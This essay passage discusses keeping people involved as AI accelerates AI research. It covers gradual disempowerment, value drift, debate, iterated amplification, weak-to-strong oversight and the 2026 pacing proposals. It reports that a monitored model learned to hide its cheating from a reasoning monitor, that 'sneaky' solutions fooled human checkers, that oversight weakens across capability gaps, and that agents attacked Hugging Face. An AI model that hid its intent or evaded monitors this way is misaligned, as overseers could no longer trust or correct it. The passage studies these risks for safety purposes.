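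In each of the encouraging cases, something outside the loop set the standard. The researchers knew how many dots were moving to the right, and a bad move in Go can lose the game. AI research has a similar check when an experiment can show that a method fails, but not on whether the field is working on the right problems or whether its tests measure anything people care about. Drift is more likely on those two questions.

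### Institutions that no longer need people

People's beliefs could stay accurate and the loop could still stop serving them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to society as a whole without any AI seizing power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy.
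2. They also serve people because they need them. A state that depends on workers, taxpayers and soldiers has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.
3. AI that replaces people's labour and thinking removes much of that need.
4. Losses in one area make losses in others more likely. Companies that need few workers can use their wealth to influence laws, for example, while AI-made culture makes the change seem normal.
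5. People could eventually lose nearly all their influence and be unable to get it back.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. In Restrepo's model, workers' share of income falls towards zero, and a state in such an economy could likewise need less from nearly everyone.

The argument also applies inside an AI company. If a company needs its researchers, they can change its plans by refusing to work on a project they think is harmful. Once AI can do the work, the company can go ahead without them. The loop then loses one of the things that kept it serving people, even though the company's models may be no worse and its managers no less well-meaning.

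Nobody has measured how much of institutions' good behaviour comes from their need for people, so the argument is a forecast based on incentives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence.

### Ownership, voting and AI advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of objections, accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that they would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. Governments could also tax any income that went to AI systems. The post therefore expects power to concentrate among a small number of people rather than everyone losing it. Its author guesses that all humans losing power despite technical alignment being solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe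 caused by misaligned AI.

A commenter, apparently Kulveit, replies that property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them. If people live on investments and benefits instead of wages, they depend even more on the state at a time when it needs them less. But the objection is still right that an owner can keep power without working. That offers little reassurance to people without much property, and a loop that serves only a few owners has already drifted from most people's interests.

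Voting could protect people who own nothing, since they don't have to be useful to vote. Kulveit and colleagues respond that elections can continue but lose their effect, for instance if politicians rely on AI to write, interpret and carry out laws that hardly anyone can understand. The reply to the post compares this to the British monarchy, since the government still collects taxes in the king's name but he doesn't control them. Another commenter objects that people noticed when British kings lost power, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. On that reading, the history fits a violent takeover better than a gradual one.

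People might also have AI advisers that warn them when their interests are at risk. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, agrees that these would help a little but expects companies and states to have stronger ones. A person can sometimes outwit a large company today because the company also relies on human thinking. A person's inexpensive AI would probably lose to a company's best model running with far more computing power. A company's AI systems can also share plans easily, which would be harder for millions of personal advisers serving people who want different things.

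Commenters on Kulveit's post reply that advisers could coordinate much better than human negotiators if their users shared enough values. One suggests a kind of parliament in which the government gives every citizen an equally powerful AI representative. That would meet the objection about unequal power, but only if the government wants to give citizens that power. Kulveit similarly concludes that people need institutions designed to protect their influence as well as good advisers.

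*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to notice it and respond. This is a strong point as long as people still want to respond, but AI may come to produce most of the culture that helps shape what they want. The post describes a future in which people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, and treat warnings as attacks on their way of life. It treats this future as coherent but unlikely, partly because people who make bad choices would visibly do worse and others would copy those who flourish. But people can copy the right examples only if they can still recognise flourishing.

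Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "alignment". In the weaker sense, aligned AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between people tolerably well. The reply says this would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, but accepts that most of the problem would go away if AI carried out what humanity would want on reflection. According to the post, even the weaker kind of alignment would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

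### Telling drift from a change of mind

AI can change someone's values without harming them. Commenters on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* discuss the French court, which read Voltaire even though his writing undermined its power. Some aristocrats became convinced that they should give up privileges. How far their views moved doesn't show whether Voltaire's wit charmed them or they learned that he was right.

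A reasonable way to judge a change in a person's aims or beliefs is to ask whether she would still endorse it after learning how it came about, hearing the best case against it and spending time away from whatever caused it. The change is harmful drift if it lasts only because she hasn't done these things, or if it has left her unable to do them fairly.

Researchers can test factual beliefs fairly simply by comparing people's answers with outcomes that neither the people nor the AI had seen. Agreement with the AI shouldn't count towards the score.

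Testing whether values drift would take a longer experiment. Researchers could randomly divide people into three groups. For several months, two groups would use AI systems that lean in opposite directions on a moral question, while the third would use no AI. They would then take the AI away, explain how each system had leaned, give everyone the strongest arguments on both sides and ask for their views again a few weeks later.

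| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both AI groups return to the view of the group without AI | The AI's influence was temporary |
| The two AI groups agree on a new view | Using AI helped people find reasons that they still accept |
| Each group stays where its own AI pushed it | The views have drifted |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that researchers outside AI companies could run such experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

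The test would miss some kinds of drift. If both AI systems shared a further bias, as Glickman and Sharot's network shared people's tendency to see sadness, both groups could agree on a new view for a bad reason. The third group could be hard to recruit and would still read what AI users write. Waiting a few weeks isn't enough on its own, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured therefore doesn't show that the original changes were illegitimate.

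### Drift without a capability gap

Drift doesn't require AI to be more capable than people. The algorithm that biased people's judgements of moving dots was a simple rule the researchers wrote. In Qiu and colleagues' model, drift requires no special ability from the AI, only trust and a failure to notice that evidence is returning to its source.

A capability gap would make drift harder to notice, because people who can't follow an adviser's work may have little to judge it by except how convincing it sounds. It could also make drift more likely, since people tend to trust a system that has often been right. Suppose an AI has 100 users and gives each user's belief a weight of 0.05. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the group still reaches the truth if each user gives the AI's belief a weight of 0.2, because 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 is exactly 1, which is the threshold. If better results in mathematics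 and programming lead users to raise that weight to 0.5, the product rises to 2.5 and exceeds the threshold. The extra trust would be reasonable for mathematics and programming, but users may extend it to questions about what to value, where the AI has no such record.

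## What could keep the loop going with people in it

Whatever keeps the loop from stalling also makes AI improve faster, which can widen a capability gap. Anthropic writes that, of the three possible futures it describes, the one where progress stalls would give governments and societies the most time to adapt. So the best ways to strengthen the loop are those that also make people more capable.

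### Against a stall

In the 10-day research cycle described earlier, speeding up human judgement saved more time than speeding up an AI that was already fast. A laboratory that wants to avoid a stall should therefore spend on speeding up whatever its researchers are waiting for, which will keep changing. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software within weeks. Repairing the flaws then became the slowest step, so a better flaw-finder would have helped very little.

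Code review is another slow step, and at Anthropic an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they are merged. The company estimates that such a review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Laboratories are already willing to spend money on this kind of automation. But people learn little from reviews they didn't do, so automated review strengthens the loop without doing much for the people in it.

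Getting laboratories to share results is harder. In Burtsev's simulation, three laboratories that shared their advances reached superintelligence in less than half the time that three secretive ones took. Real laboratories are becoming more secretive, as Weston and Foerster observe in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, and Anthropic withheld the causes of its speed-up partly so that others couldn't copy them. It would be safer for laboratories to share methods for checking AI's work than methods for making AI stronger.

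Weston and Foerster's proposal for benchmarks that reward research done with people has some indirect support. Developers usually reward a model for its next reply, so it tends to answer at once even when a request is vague. In *CollabLLM*, Shirley Wu and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded replies by how well the whole conversation with a simulated user turned out. In a test with 201 people, user satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. But a satisfied user may have contributed nothing, so a benchmark for co-improvement would also have to test whether the person and the AI do better together than the AI does alone.

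Such a benchmark would be expensive. At the rates Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid, 400 hours of testing cost $60,000 with people and $1,600 with agents. Developers test models constantly during training, so they will tend to prefer tests that don't require people. Public funders could pay for the tests that do.

### Explanations that weaker judges can check

People can follow a more capable system only if it shows its work in a form they can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to train models to do this on school mathematics problems. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow. People checking them under a time limit made nearly twice as many mistakes as with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

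The researchers then added a much weaker model as a judge. They rewarded the strong model for convincing the judge, with correct solutions in a helpful role and wrong ones in a sneaky role. The judge learned from both. As training went on, people became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, but the sneaky ones fooled them more often. The strong model also solved fewer problems than a model trained only for right answers.

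Debate between AI systems gives a weak judge more help. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. That is encouraging, given that Hackenburg and colleagues found people are poor at sensing when a single persuasive AI is making things up. However, the debaters could quote the story, and a proposal for a new training method may contain nothing as easy to verify as a quotation.

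### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, turned the cycle between people and AI into a training procedure called iterated amplification. He described it with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018). Each round has three steps:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines the answers. With these helpers, the person does better than alone.
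2. Developers train a new model to imitate the answers that the person and the helpers produced together.
3. The person starts the next round with copies of the new model as helpers, and can take on harder questions.

This is a formal version of mutual augmentation. The person improves the model by providing judgement for it to imitate, and the model improves the person's performance by serving as a tool. The person doesn't need to learn anything from one round to the next.

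Errors could build up over the rounds, and a simple calculation, which isn't Christiano's, shows when. Suppose the model gets a small share *e* of its answers wrong. The person splits each question into *k* parts and catches a share *c* of the wrong answers, and any that slip through spoil the result. The person's own mistakes and imperfect imitation add a further share *d*. The new model's error rate is then roughly

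$$e_{\text{next}} = k(1-c)\,e + d$$

Errors stay limited only if *k*(1 − *c*) is below 1. With five parts (*k* = 5) and a person who catches 90% of wrong answers (*c* = 0.9), the product is 0.5, and if *d* is 1%, the error rate settles at 2%. If the person catches only 70%, the product is 1.5, and a model that starts with a 1% error rate reaches 2.5% after one round, 4.8% after two and 8.1% after three. This condition is similar to the one for loop strength, but it concerns whether mistakes grow. As questions get harder, *c* will probably fall, so a procedure that worked for many rounds could start to fail.

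The person and the helpers must also do better together than the model does alone, or imitating them will make the next model worse. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when the AI is the stronger partner, pairs usually don't outperform it. But in those experiments, people mostly made the final decision after seeing an AI's complete answer. In amplification, the person divides the question, and dividing the work was associated with better results. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a model imitates the team perfectly in training but behaves differently elsewhere.

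Christiano and his co-authors tested the method on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a short program playing the person. The model learned to solve the problems without seeing correct answers, and training was at worst modestly slower than when it was given them. This shows that the method can work when a question splits cleanly. Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried a related method for summarizing books, this time with real people. They judged summaries of short passages and then summaries of those summaries, so they didn't have to read the whole book. The final summaries matched human quality for only about 5% of books. Research questions may be even harder to split, because a flaw in an experiment can lie in how the parts fit together.

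### How well weak overseers do

A weak supervisor can sometimes train a stronger model without splitting the task. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the imperfect answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its teacher, perhaps because it already had the ability and the answers only had to show what people wanted. In the 2026 work on this problem described earlier, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap, but Anthropic couldn't cleanly carry their methods over to full-sized models. The agents did nearly all of the research, so such results might help people oversee AI while giving them a smaller part in working out how to do it.

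Overseers can also read a model's reasoning. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o monitor a stronger model as it solved programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the model's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the stronger model too heavily on the monitor's judgements, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention. A developer therefore has to give up some control over a model's reasoning to keep it informative.

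Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight weakens as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They had language models play games between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess. They then calculated what happens when trusted models check slightly stronger ones, which become the overseers for the next step. For a total gap of 400 points, at which a stronger chess player would be expected to score about 10 out of 11, the calculated success rate was 52% in debates and 10% when overseers had to find a hidden flaw in code. Both rates fell further for larger gaps.

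The games are artificial, and a real laboratory can examine a model many times. Still, these experiments support taking small steps from one model to the next and having people use the last model they could verify to check its successor. This approach conflicts with the wish to make each new model as capable as possible.

### Teaching and deliberate practice

Helpers, monitors and debates improve the checking but don't make the checkers more capable, which AI built to teach might do. The tutor that gave hints in Bastani and colleagues' experiment largely prevented the loss caused by ordinary ChatGPT. A laboratory could set up its coding agents to teach too, for example by having them ask researchers to predict an experiment's result before seeing it. Learning this way takes somewhat longer than handing everything over, as it did in Shen and Tamkin's trial, and employers would have to accept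 that delay. Nobody has tested a teaching system on AI researchers.

Aviation has more experience keeping up skills that machines have taken over. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots' hand-flying skills were a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and noticing a failed instrument. Pilots who said they usually followed along while the automation flew tended to do better. A researcher needs the same kind of mental skills to oversee AI, which suggests that glancing at results won't keep her in practice.

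A researcher who practices her skills by working without AI one day in ten loses at most 10% of her output. The loss is 5% if AI doubles her output and about 9% if AI multiplies it by 12. Her work on those days would also show whether she is losing skills, which is otherwise hard to measure. Airlines keep their pilots in training partly because regulators require it of all of them, so no airline loses business by doing it, but AI laboratories have no such rule.

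### Against drift of aims

Taking advice from several AI systems should make it harder for one system's bias to circulate through the loop. In the earlier example from Qiu and colleagues' model, 100 users who had come to trust their AI too much reached a product of 2.5, above the lock-in threshold of 1. Dividing them into five separate groups of 20, each with its own AI, lowers the product to 0.5. But real systems aren't separate, because developers train them on much of the same text. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models get better. Someone who consults three of them may in effect be getting only one opinion. A human colleague who hasn't asked any of them may be a more useful second source.

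Outside evaluators can ask whether a company still measures the right things. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give evaluators ongoing "employee-like" access, and he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in it or depend on it financially. In the earlier, separate study of the company's speed-up, METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed, so readers at least knew how much they had to take on trust.

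Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, but the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire were narrower. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, each firm has a set task. Apollo, for example, tests whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors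 but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

Most of these evaluators look for dangerous models and weak safeguards. Drift could continue in a company that passes every such test, because nobody has asked the evaluators to check whether its models leave users better off by the users' own standards.

Another safeguard is to reserve some decisions for people. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a written rule may achieve little by itself. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight those policies expect. The software company in He and colleagues' study had the same problem when its reviewers no longer had time for all the pull requests. A laboratory would do better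 to reserve a few large decisions, such as what the next model should be good at and whether to release it, and give people weeks to make them.

### The Turing Trap

Nearly all these measures cost time or money, and a developer can save both by replacing people instead. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that AI developers, businesses and governments all have too strong an incentive to replace people. Developers have long aimed for machines that match people, as in Alan Turing's conversation test. Businesses could save on wages, and governments tax work more heavily than machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at over 25% and equipment and software at about 5%, so a firm can profit from replacing a worker even if the machine is no more productive.

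Brynjolfsson thinks augmentation could create more value than automation in the long run. He points out that automating every task in ancient Greece would have given people plenty of leisure but none of the goods invented since. Augmented workers also stay necessary, which lets them bargain for a share of what they produce. People who have been replaced lose the economic and political power they would need to change the incentives to automate.

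Taxes probably matter little to a leading AI laboratory, which spends heavily on computing and gains a great deal from being first. Time matters more, since in the earlier example a rival that removed its people closed a six-month lead in about six weeks. Even if the leader is right that human judgement makes AI safer, it could still lose its customers, investors and influence over how the technology develops.

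Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. But that assumes each laboratory prefers racing even if its rival slows down. A laboratory that fears losing control of its own models may be glad to slow down if it can be sure that others are doing the same, as Anthropic says it would be. If most laboratories are like that, reliable verification could be enough to end the race, but if one of them just wants to win, the others need a law to make it slow down.

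### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Governments had already shown they could delay individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been suspended for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6.

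Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further in September. It gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The plan started with embedded evaluators, because a promise to slow down means little unless somebody can verify it. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with countries such as China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that the companies may need exemptions from competition law, which normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back. A model that reached a set level of ability would have to pass safety checks before going further.

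The White House instead produced an accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering making it binding. By December the accord had produced mainly a timetable. After a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). None of these commitments limits how fast the companies develop AI.

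Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that would include risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, broader pacing of the frontier and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

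Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how inadequate he finds a 14-day wait. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would take a year to a year and a half, close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because older models can continue the research during each wait.

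A fixed wait slows a fast loop proportionally more than a slow one. A 14-day wait lengthens a six-month generation by about 8% and a one-month generation by almost half. A 90-day wait makes a one-month generation four times as long.

Requiring every company to wait would also make it easier to keep people involved. In an earlier example, human review added a week to every round, and people had to contribute enough to make up for the delay. If every company has to wait 60 days anyway, each can do its review during the wait without falling behind. This works for judging finished models but not for the many smaller decisions made during development, where a laboratory could still save time by leaving people out.

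### The case against slowing down

Many opponents of a slowdown argue that someone else would win. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for one on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto thinks China is too far behind for the United States to lose its lead by slowing down, which suggests a short slowdown is safe but doesn't justify a long one. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Beijing has some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wants both cooperation with China and strict limits on the chips it can buy. Without China's cooperation, a slowdown can last only as long as the American lead.

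A year's delay in AI would also lead to a great many deaths if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. However, doctors and biologists could still use existing models during a delay, and Anthropic expects today's AI to change the world considerably even if it never improves. Slowing AI research would therefore probably do less harm than slowing the use of AI.

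Some critics who would welcome limits don't trust the people proposing them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects to industry self-regulation. Rules written by the leading companies could make it harder for others to catch up. This is a reason for governments to write the rules, which Amodei also calls for in his second essay, but it isn't an argument against slowing down.

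### A limit tied to human ability

On the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for limiting how smart AI becomes relative to people, because even an AI with perfectly good aims could escape human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the limit would rise as safety methods improve and as people's abilities grow.

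This could reverse the incentive that Brynjolfsson describes. A company that wanted to build a more capable AI would have a reason to make people more capable first, so teaching and practice would help it compete instead of holding it back.

The proposal is far from a working rule. For the AI side, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) adds that the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. But Diario TI notes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also notes that the essay doesn't say who would check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the limit.

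Measuring human ability would be at least as difficult. If people could use AI on the test, every better model would raise their scores, and the limit would rise with the technology it was supposed to hold back. The people who oversee the models would have to take the test themselves, without AI.
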